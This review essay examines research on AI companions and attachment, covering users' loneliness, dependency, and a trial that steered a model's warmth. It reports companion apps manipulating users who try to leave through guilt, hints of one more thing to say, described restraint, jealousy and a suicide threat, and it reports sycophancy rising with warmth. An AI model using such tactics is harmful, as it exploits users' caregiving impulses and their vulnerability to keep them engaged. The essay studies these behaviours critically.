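AI companions also give up nothing to be with their users. When a friend leaves a party to take a call, the caller has some evidence that he matters to her. A companion would answer any other subscriber just as quickly, so its attention should do less to convince a user that he is worth caring about.

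Users don't always take this lack of sacrifice into account. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded that he probably did love her. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but a supportive reply influenced their judgement just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The lack of sacrifice may therefore have little effect on whether a bond forms. It could matter more later, when the user considers what the companion's attention was worth.

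Ownership is a bigger problem for the argument that companions are reliably available. A companion may be available at every hour, but the company that owns it can change its personality overnight, which no one can do to a human partner. De Freitas suggests that app updates, which some users experience as a loss, could make a companion's support seem unreliable and so produce anxious attachment. Attachment theory would predict this, since it traces anxiety to inconsistent care.

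### Companions that seem to need their users

People want to give comfort as well as receive it. Psychologists attribute the wish to give it to a caregiving system, which motivates people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas argues that some AI companions exploit this system by appearing distressed when a user tries to leave. A user attached to his companion would then have reason to stay both to keep a source of comfort and to avoid abandoning someone who seems to need him.

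De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. Companies that make money from time spent on their apps have an incentive to encourage it. He suggests it could also reduce contact with people, if users give a companion the care they would otherwise give friends. He thinks teenagers and older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after may be especially vulnerable.

His main evidence is an audit of how companions respond to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, an AI model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the companion's reply. Across the first five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative,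 with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish gave no manipulative replies.

In an experiment to test whether such replies work, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the results of the audit and the experiment. The percentages total more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

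| Reply to a goodbye | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds |
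| Fear of missing out | Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% | Not tested |

All five tactics tested kept people talking longer, but the results give little support to caregiving capture. The begging message fits that idea best, yet it kept people for the shortest time. In the audit, such messages made up only about 8% of all replies from the five apps. Guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of the messages. Curiosity and anger explained some of the effect, and politeness probably played a part. Among 250 people who kept typing after a manipulative message, three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

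De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play little part after such a short acquaintance. They compared five-minute with 15-minute conversations and found no difference, but only for the message that hinted at one more thing to say. De Freitas has since made two predictions that would test the idea properly, though neither has been tested yet. The first is that simulated distress will keep people talking longer if they are more attached to the companion. The second is that feeling responsible for a companion will help to explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after allowing for how attached they are.

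Each conversation in the audit was with a new user, so the results show only how the apps treat strangers. According to a note that accompanies Ainsworth's scales, even 10 to 15 minutes of observation is very unlikely to capture how a mother typically behaves with her baby, and four exchanges with a chatbot may be just as unrepresentative. Many users also leave without saying goodbye, which gives the companion no farewell to respond to. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% included a farewell, though the share was higher in longer conversations.

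The interviews by Chen and Hiniker are more informative about established relationships, since most of the participants' relationships had lasted at least three months. Thirteen of the 16 participants also shared extracts from their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not believe her when she said yes. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was troubling it. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions, a sense of responsibility that the experiment with Jessie did not find.

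One AI companion sent a woman jealous messages while she was visiting her boyfriend. Another threatened to kill himself when a user tried to end the relationship, which left her afraid to try another companion.

The sample was sixteen volunteers who chose which extracts to share, so it can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but interviews with users are weak evidence of what designers intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a character made by a user and based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. A model that imitates fictional lovers could also produce jealous scenes that nobody at the company planned.

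Whatever its origin, this behaviour changes what attachment theory predicts. A companion that repeatedly demands proof of love acts like a very anxious partner. A user who came for comfort ends up comforting the companion, which makes it a poor safe haven even though it is always available.

### Human flatterers and better products

Defenders of AI companions can reply that people flatter and cling too. After a participant in the experiment with Jessie posted about it on Reddit, several commenters compared the chatbot's farewell to possessive or manipulative relationships they had known. The reply is fair in that companions should be compared with the partners people actually have, who are often flawed. For someone whose last partner was controlling, a companion that only flatters may be an improvement.

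When a human partner clings, he usually has a real need, and comforting him does him some good. If an AI companion feels nothing, as most people assume, comforting it mainly benefits the company that runs it. Human flattery also has limits, because a man's friends may disagree about whether he was right to walk out or should apologise. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the user's side much more often than people did.

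A better reply is that companies can remove these features. Flourish let users leave without manipulating them. Ibrahim and colleagues made sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, and Kirk and colleagues varied a model's relationship-seeking behaviour by degrees. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy without trying to increase it, and stop ending every message with a question.

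De Freitas would keep constant availability, empathy and validation, and remove guilt appeals, simulated distress and abrupt updates. Ainsworth's scale suggests that AI companions should sometimes disagree tactfully instead of validating the user.

Developers may also be able to find problems before releasing a product. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is exploring simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users to see which behaviours contribute to unhealthy attachments.

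Companies may not make these changes. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of model, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, rather than that its advice was more useful.

Manipulative farewells carry some commercial risk. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people imagined receiving different farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The begging message scored 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral one. But the hint at one more thing to say scored only 43, so companies have little reason to give up the tactic that kept people longest. Recognizing the manipulation may give users some protection. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar on the same research, De Freitas (2026) reports that people were less likely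 to stay out of curiosity when they saw the message as manipulative.

Flattery and clinging are therefore faults of particular products, and evidence of them in one app shouldn't count against another. Better design can't remove every difference from human relationships, though, because even the best AI companion can't be physically present.

### What carries over to companions

| Claim about human attachment | Does it apply to AI companions? | Reason |
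|---|---|---|
| A responsive figure gives comfort. | Carries over | People in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt understood by an AI, and increasingly so over three weeks. |
| People can bond with a figure that can't protect them. | Carries over | Monkeys clung to cloth dummies, and the feeling of safety doesn't depend on real protection. |
| Inconsistent support makes people anxious. | Probably carries over | Companies can alter or withdraw a companion, but the effect on users' attachment anxiety needs a direct test. |
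| Reliable availability makes people secure. | Fails if the companion mainly agrees | Sensitivity also requires an appropriate response, which is sometimes a tactful no. |
| Partners adjust to each other's aims. | Fails | A companion seldom insists on anything, and users can't negotiate with the company through it. |
| The figure can act when the person is in danger. | Fails | A companion can at most advise its user to get help. |
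| Repairing misunderstandings builds confidence in a relationship. | Unknown | The evidence comes from infants and their mothers. |
| A figure's distress makes it harder to leave. | Unknown | Some of the people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt obliged to care for their companions, but guilt did not explain why people stayed in the farewell experiment. |
| A sensitive figure makes a person more secure with others. | Unknown | Finding out would take a long trial of a companion that is willing to disagree and lets its users leave. |

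## Separating who turns to companions from what companions do to them

Lonely people have more reason to use an AI companion, as the compensation hypothesis would predict. A company that surveys its users may therefore find that the heaviest users are also the loneliest, even if the product has no effect on anyone. That finding alone would not show that the product causes harm. Researchers call this problem selection, because people select themselves into the group of users and may differ from everyone else before they start.

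### How selection can look like harm

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely and average 7 on a ten-point loneliness scale, while the other 800 average 3. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others become heavy users of an AI companion that has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (average 7) | 100 | 100 |
| Other people (average 3) | 80 | 720 |
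| Average loneliness of the whole column | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The heavy users are 1.7 points lonelier than everyone else, although the companion had no effect on their loneliness. If it had made each of them one point less lonely, they would still average 4.2 and look worse off than the others.

Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users fully solves this problem only if loneliness is measured accurately. In this example, an accurate measure would show both groups averaging 7. If a questionnaire put a random quarter of each group in the wrong category, the heavy users it labeled as lonely would average 6.2 and the rest of those labeled lonely would average 4.2, because more of the heavy users really are lonely. A study that controls for loneliness with a few survey questions has the same weakness.

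Selection also affects who keeps using a companion. Some people stop because they have made friends and no longer need it, so the remaining users are lonelier. Others stop because it made them feel worse, which leaves the more satisfied users. A survey of people who have used an app for a year misses both groups.

### Attachment anxiety and chatbot use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, compared people's questionnaire answers with what they typed to ChatGPT. They gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a 12-item version of the ECR, which asks about romantic partners, and a questionnaire about their experience of ChatGPT. They also used software that counts types of words to analyse 19,930 messages from exported chat histories. Only 105 of the histories were usable, so the language results come from a smaller group.

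Two other studies used only questionnaires. Heng and Zhang, in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese adults in 2024. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 American chatbot users in two age groups, 18 to 24 and 48 to 54.

| Study | What the researchers compared with attachment anxiety | Correlation | Source of the second measure |
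|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Emotional engagement with ChatGPT | .40 | Self-report |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotional words in messages | .31 | Chat histories |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of messages | .05 (not significant) | Chat histories |
| Heng and Zhang | Problematic use of conversational AI | .475 | Self-report |
| Greenwood and Shang | Finding chatbots easier to deal with than people | .15 | Self-report |
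| Greenwood and Shang | How often people use chatbots | Not significant | Self-report |

Anxious people did not use chatbots more in either study that checked. They seem to differ from other people in what they use chatbots for, so with a general chatbot, selection probably affects emotional use more than total use. Sorting ChatGPT users by message count would not pick out the anxious ones, but sorting them by how often they look for comfort might. Dedicated companions could be different, since few people download one for practical help.

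Even the anxious users in the study by Wang and colleagues mostly wanted practical help. The researchers read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and 100 from ten highly avoidant ones. Homework and technical questions made up 59% of the anxious users' messages and 77% of the avoidant users' messages, while self-expression made up 13% and 7%. One or two people could account for the difference in self-expression.

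Both measures behind the correlation of .40 are self-reported, so people who tend to describe their feelings strongly could score higher on both. The result for emotional words is more reliable because software counted them. But someone who writes emotionally to ChatGPT may write that way to everybody, so the words don't show a bond with ChatGPT.

Heng and Zhang's questions on problematic use, such as whether the person has tried and failed to cut down, come closer to measuring dependence. They argue that anxious people become emotionally attached to the AI and that this attachment then leads to problematic use. But they collected all their data at once, so they had to assume that order and could not test it. Emotional attachment and problematic use also correlated at .799, high enough to suggest that the two scales partly measure the same thing. Among people who seldom attribute human qualities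 to AI, anxiety had almost no link with problematic use once the model controlled for emotional attachment.

ScienceBlog's *Falling for the Algorithm* describes a survey led by Qian Chen of 466 regular ChatGPT users. In it, anxiously attached people were more prone to "emotional dependence" on ChatGPT, but no figure is given for how much more. The article uses "emotional dependence" to mean strong emotional bonds, which people can form without becoming dependent.

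Findings conflict on how attachment anxiety relates to trust in AI. Wang and colleagues found that anxious people trusted ChatGPT's information more. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* cites earlier work by Gillath and colleagues in which people's trust in AI fell when the researchers made them feel more anxious about attachment and rose when they made them feel more secure. Selection might explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues recruited only people who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in two weeks, so their sample may have missed anxious people who distrust AI.

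### What is known about avoidant users

People high in attachment avoidance might stay away from companions because they dislike closeness, or prefer them because companions make few demands. In the study by Wang and colleagues, avoidant people trusted ChatGPT slightly less (coefficient −0.15) and felt it had done less to make them capable (−0.17). Avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement, the number of messages or any type of language the researchers measured.

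Lin and Hou's interviews suggest why some avoidant people might value a chatbot anyway. Three of the seven students they interviewed described themselves as avoidant. One said AI might be a "crutch" that spared them from being vulnerable with another person. Another avoided turning to a partner when emotions were strongest, but felt able to turn to AI at any time. The secure students described AI more as a tool for sorting out their thoughts.

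Seven people can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is. The students also chose their own attachment style after the interviewer explained the categories and before answering questions about AI, so some may have described their use in a way that fitted the label. If the pattern is real, it would be easy to miss in usage data, because an avoidant user might open the app only a few times a month, on the nights when he would otherwise have to talk to his partner.

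### Disclosure, human support and wellbeing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed 4,664 chat sessions from the 237 who shared their histories. Their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

This study is the source of the contrast between the 92.9% of people who showed companionship-style behaviour and the 11.8% who reported it. The contrast is less striking in the original, where the 11.8% were people who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, from a list that allowed one answer. Among people who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one companion-like conversation, which could include role-play. Someone who uses Character.AI mainly for entertainment could truthfully choose another main reason and still be counted in the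 92.9%.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48 after controlling for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use (how often people used chatbots and how far they had built them into their routines). The link also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship (−0.32) or from their chats (−0.27), so it is unlikely to come only from how people answered one question.

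Zhang and colleagues also report that the link was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively. Their coefficients imply that intensive companionship users were no worse off than light ones, but lacked the advantage that intensive users had in the rest of the sample. Among people with other main reasons for use, greater intensity went with higher wellbeing (a slope of 0.30). For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to that slope, which leaves it at about zero.

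The result for self-disclosure is more worrying. Among other users, willingness to share personal matters with chatbots was associated with slightly higher wellbeing (0.08). Among companionship users, the association was 0.38 lower, so those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing (about −0.30). This result depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. When the researchers used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, the difference was only −0.11 and not significant.

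People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them. If companions made up for missing human support, the link between companionship use and wellbeing should have been more favourable among these people, but the researchers found no sign of that. The size of someone's social network was also much more strongly related to wellbeing (about 0.5) than any measure of their chatbot use.

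The study measured wellbeing only once, so it cannot show whether disclosure lowered it. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that people with low wellbeing may seek companionship from chatbots and tell them more. This is plausible because, among the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more to disclose, and would score low on wellbeing whether or not the conversation helped. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) implies an effect that a single survey cannot establish.

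How long people had used chatbots was unrelated to their wellbeing. If companions gradually harmed people, long-term users should have lower wellbeing, so this is weak evidence against lasting harm. It is weak because most participants did not use chatbots mainly for companionship, and those who felt harmed may have stopped using them.

Other similar surveys have found the opposite association. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, by 1.2 points on a three-question scale, and the difference was larger among people with weaker social networks. Among the 168 users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. Neither result shows whether the AI affected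 loneliness, because older people who take up a new technology may already be livelier than those who don't, and the loneliest users may come to depend on it most.

Following people over time helps only if the comparison group is going through similar things. Researchers at Aalto University compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by other groups and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Replika users' posts, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But the 18 companion users they interviewed often said they had started during loneliness, grief or a break-up. A break-up could lead someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts for months afterwards.

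### Following the same people for a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each survey covered the previous four months and asked how often participants had turned to a chatbot for conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so. All participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt and answered broader questions about social connection.

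Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of both. For two surveys, in January and May, it amounts to two equations:

- Isolation in May = *a* × isolation in January + *b* × chatbot use in January + everything else
- Chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × isolation in January + everything else

*b* and *d* can both be positive. A positive *b* means that people who used chatbots more in January were more isolated in May than their January isolation would predict, as they would be if chatbots caused harm. A positive *d* means that isolated people later used chatbots more, a selection effect.

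The basic version of this model still mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose Ben usually rates his isolation at 6 and his chatbot use at 5, while Ana usually rates hers at 2 and 1. Ben will score higher than Ana on both in every survey, and part of that permanent difference can appear in the results as an effect of one on the other. A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual level and analyses only departures from it. If Ben's use rises to 6 one winter, his scores provide some evidence of harm if his isolation rises to 7 in the spring, but none if it is still 6, however much lonelier he is than Ana.

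Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more, and that increased use predicted increased isolation four months later. People who felt less socially connected also went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. The link from increased use to later isolation is the best evidence here that chatbots make people lonelier, provided that it comes from changes within people. Anyone relying on it would need to check that the model separated those changes from permanent differences between people, such as those between Ben and Ana.

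Even the random-intercept model only removes differences between people that stay constant. If Ben falls ill, he may talk to a chatbot more in the first month and lose touch with friends over the next six, and the effect of the illness would then appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about some events of this kind, including moves, break-ups and new relationships, and found that major life events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use. That makes these explanations less likely, but illness or depression could still affect both chatbot use and contact with friends.

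A single question measured emotional isolation. With several questions, researchers can check whether the answers agree and average out some of the noise, but with one they can't tell a real change from a bad day. Noise usually hides effects, but it can also create false ones, as the rough questionnaire did in the town of 1,000. If Ben's January answer understates how isolated he is, the model only partly adjusts for his isolation and may wrongly attribute the rest of its effect to his heavy chatbot use.

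In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests another explanation for why the two measures gave different results. Social connection may be a stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatbot use would be more likely to change how isolated they feel than their sense of connection. That is reasonable, but a significant result on one measure and a non-significant one on the other don't show that the two effects differ. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

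If isolation and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other, average use should probably have risen over the year, and it didn't. A small effect, or one confined to a few people, could still fit the data.

### Evidence that could show deeper insecurity

Feeling isolated is different from being insecurely attached. A man whose friends have moved away may feel isolated for a year and still expect people to treat him well. To show that a companion deepens insecurity, a study would have to find that users fear rejection or distrust closeness more than they did before.

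None of these studies measured that. Yan's review of the wider literature likewise found that none of its 22 empirical studies supported a firm causal model. Folk and Dunn's design could do much to separate selection from the companion's effects if researchers replaced the question on isolation with the ECR, gave it to people before they started using a companion, and repeated it for a year or more. If anxiety rose after months of unusually heavy use, that would be evidence that the companion contributed to it. Random assignment would provide stronger evidence because it removes selection. In a 28-day randomized study reported by Fortune (2026), people assigned to personal conversations with AI became lonelier than a control group.

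The single surveys are still useful for identifying who may need protection. Wang and colleagues regard anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group, partly because they trusted ChatGPT more but weren't significantly more worried about relying on it. Whether they really worry no more than others is uncertain, because worry was measured with one question and the estimate pointed to more worry (0.18). But if anxiously attached users do worry less than their reliance warrants, a company can't treat their lack of complaint as approval.

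For an individual user, the best evidence is usually his own past. If a man has talked to a companion every night for a year, his old messages and his sister's memory may show whether he was avoiding people before he installed it. If he was, the companion did not start the problem. If he began to doubt his friends only after months of nightly conversations, and doubted them less during a month when he hardly used the app, the case against the companion is much stronger, though a new job or an illness at the same time would weaken it.

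## Testing whether people want a companion more while liking it less

A man who has talked to a companion every night for a year may find that he looks forward to the conversations more than he enjoys them. Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting". The two usually go together. If he wants the conversations more over time without enjoying them more, he may be becoming dependent on them.

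### Why wanting can outgrow liking

The distinction comes from Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan. In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the rat experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas stopped eating and pursued nothing, but still licked their lips when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine systems of other rats, those rats pursued food harder but showed no sign of liking it more.

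Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these results. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to reminders of the drug. Those reminders then set off strong wanting, whether or not the person still enjoys the drug, and can do so years after they quit. Most people who try a drug never become addicted. Even with heroin, only 25% to 40% do. For the man with the companion, the reminder might be a notification or the hour before bed.

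The theory was about drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now think that some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show the same pattern. They also report that uncertainty can strengthen wanting, since rats were drawn more to a signal that predicted a reward half the time than to one that predicted it every time. That may help explain why, in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint at one more thing to say kept people talking longest. But a few extra minutes with an unfamiliar companion are very different from a drive that builds up over months.

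Wanting can grow while liking stays the same. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time and liked it as much as ever. A user who still enjoys every conversation with a companion could therefore be dependent on it.

A growing gap between wanting and liking can also be harmless. A couple married for twenty years may find each other less exciting than they used to, yet miss each other more when apart. They have also gained support and a better understanding of each other. A study has to measure these benefits, as well as liking and wanting, to distinguish dependence from a settled bond.

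### How the trial controlled a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured all three in their four-week trial. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned how strongly the model sought a relationship and whether the person discussed personal and emotional matters or British government policy. They also randomly assigned whether the model could remember past chats, which made little difference.

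The researchers used a steering vector to control the model's manner. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer to change its replies in a particular way. Kirk and colleagues started with thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant replies more likely.

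The researchers could add all of the vector (+1), add half (+0.5), leave it out (0), or subtract half or all of it (−0.5 and −1). At +1 the model joked, talked about its feelings and showed interest in the user, while at −1 it was formal and impersonal. Below, "warm" models are those at the two positive settings and "cold" models are those at the two negative ones.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. In simulated chats, a request to be less friendly lowered the relationship-seeking scores of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale. The same kind of request changed the steered models' scores by less than a quarter of a point.

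The dial that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model at settings slightly beyond those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore come from agreement and flattery.

### What changed over four weeks

Participants rated the model after every conversation and each Friday answered questions about their attachment to it. All figures in the table are points on scales from 0 to 100.

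| Measure | Warm models compared with cold ones, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +5.4 | The warm models' advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week, and faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week, and faster with warmer models |
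| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm models' advantage in engagement shrank over the month, but more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. The warm models were still rated slightly higher at the end.

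Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement normally fades and attachment grows in a good human relationship. They argue that the trial shows something different because people also felt less understood as the weeks passed. This is the right kind of evidence, but the effect is small. Over the month, ratings of feeling understood fell about 3 points more with the warmest models than with the least warm. Warm models had an average advantage of 10 points, so people using them still felt much better understood. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic model's advantage in making people feel understood grew.

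The health results better support the claim that the bond brought no benefit. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, people with warm and cold models differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.05 in social health. The margins of error rule out a difference much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation either way. Warm models improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.9 points more than cold models did, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

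The choice of topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent better. Alternatively, thinking about a personal problem every weekday may be bad for people's mood, whoever they discuss it with.

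At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. Saying goodbye took time and did not increase their pay, but 44% chose to do it. They reported far more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). Warm models did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

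### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at the +0.5 setting. At full strength the model put some people off, perhaps because heavy displays of emotion and claims to have a life story seem false coming from a machine. This differs from most addictions, in which a larger dose usually produces more dependence.

Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical leading model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at +0.27, which is not far below the peak. A company therefore can't assume that a restrained general chatbot carries less risk than an effusive companion app. But the study assigned people to models at random, and someone who seeks out a passionate AI boyfriend may well respond more strongly to the top setting than an average British adult does.

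### The four profiles

Average trends cannot show whether the same people wanted the model more and liked it less. Some participants could have grown sadder at the end of each week while others came to like the model less. So Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in liking from the ratings after each conversation, and their trend in wanting from the weekly question about sadness.

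| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% (both grew together) | 12.7% (satisfied without wanting more) |
| Liking fell | 23.4% (signs of dependency) | 19.1% (lost interest) |

The 23% figure is easy to overinterpret. Each person's trend in wanting is based on about four answers to one question, so one answer given on a bad day could reverse it. If both trends had been random, about a quarter of the participants would have fallen into each of the four cells, including the one for dependency.

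The cells are uneven, so the trends were not all noise. But a fairer calculation gives no more cause for alarm. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people (44.8 + 23.4) and liking fell in 42.5% (23.4 + 19.1). If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of people (68.2% of 42.5%) would have shown signs of dependency. Only 23.4% did, because liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

The profiles may also miss some of the people who matter most. Someone whose wanting rose sharply while his liking rose slightly would be classed as having both grow together. Under Robinson and Berridge's theory, the widening gap would be a warning sign. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by subtracting each person's trend in liking from their trend in wanting. The gap grew more in the conditions that most resembled companionship, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations.

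### How many extra cases warmth produced

Comparing the warm and cold groups is more informative than the overall 23%, because noise should produce about the same number of false cases in each. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people would have to be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk.

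The researchers started from an odds ratio of 1.32. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20.5% of people with cold models fit the dependency profile, their odds are 0.205 ÷ 0.795, or 0.258. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.340 for people with warm models, which is a chance of 25.4%. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, or about one more person in every 20 (1 ÷ 0.049).

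The number needed to harm differs slightly between versions of the paper. For warm models compared with cold ones, it is 20 in one version and 23 in another. A figure of 23 means about 4.3 extra cases per 100 people (100 ÷ 23). For people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, the figures are 12 and 11. A figure of 11 means about 9.1 extra cases per 100.

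About a fifth of the people with cold models fit the profile, so roughly four in five of the cases among people with warm models would probably have occurred without the warmth. The odds ratios imply that about 18% showed "signs of dependency" even among people who debated policy with a formal, impersonal chatbot. It's hard to believe that so many of them were becoming dependent on it, so the profile must pick up a good deal besides dependence. "Harm" here means only that a person fits the profile.

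The statistical evidence is moderate. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase in risk. With ordinary two-sided tests, the result for warm models would be significant in one version of the paper and borderline in the other. The result for emotional topics alone (a number needed to harm of 28) would not be significant. The combined result would still be clearly significant.

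### Whether sadness measures wanting

The trial measured wanting by participants' agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". But people can feel such sadness when they are attached to a companion without being dependent on it, as was probably true of the widowed teacher who missed hers during an outage.

Addiction research also separates distress from wanting. Robinson and Berridge point out that people become addicted to cocaine even though quitting may cause only mild and fairly brief withdrawal symptoms, and that many relapse long after any distress has passed. A user could be sad to lose a companion but feel no urge to open the app, or feel a strong urge every evening without being sad.

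The timing adds to the doubt, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when the conversations ended for good on Friday instead of pausing until Monday. Much of the upward trend may therefore reflect sadness about a real goodbye, which people can also feel when a pleasant evening class ends.

People may also not know what they want. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because it differs from wanting in the ordinary sense and need not involve a conscious goal. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A weekly questionnaire would not have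 detected this "wanting".

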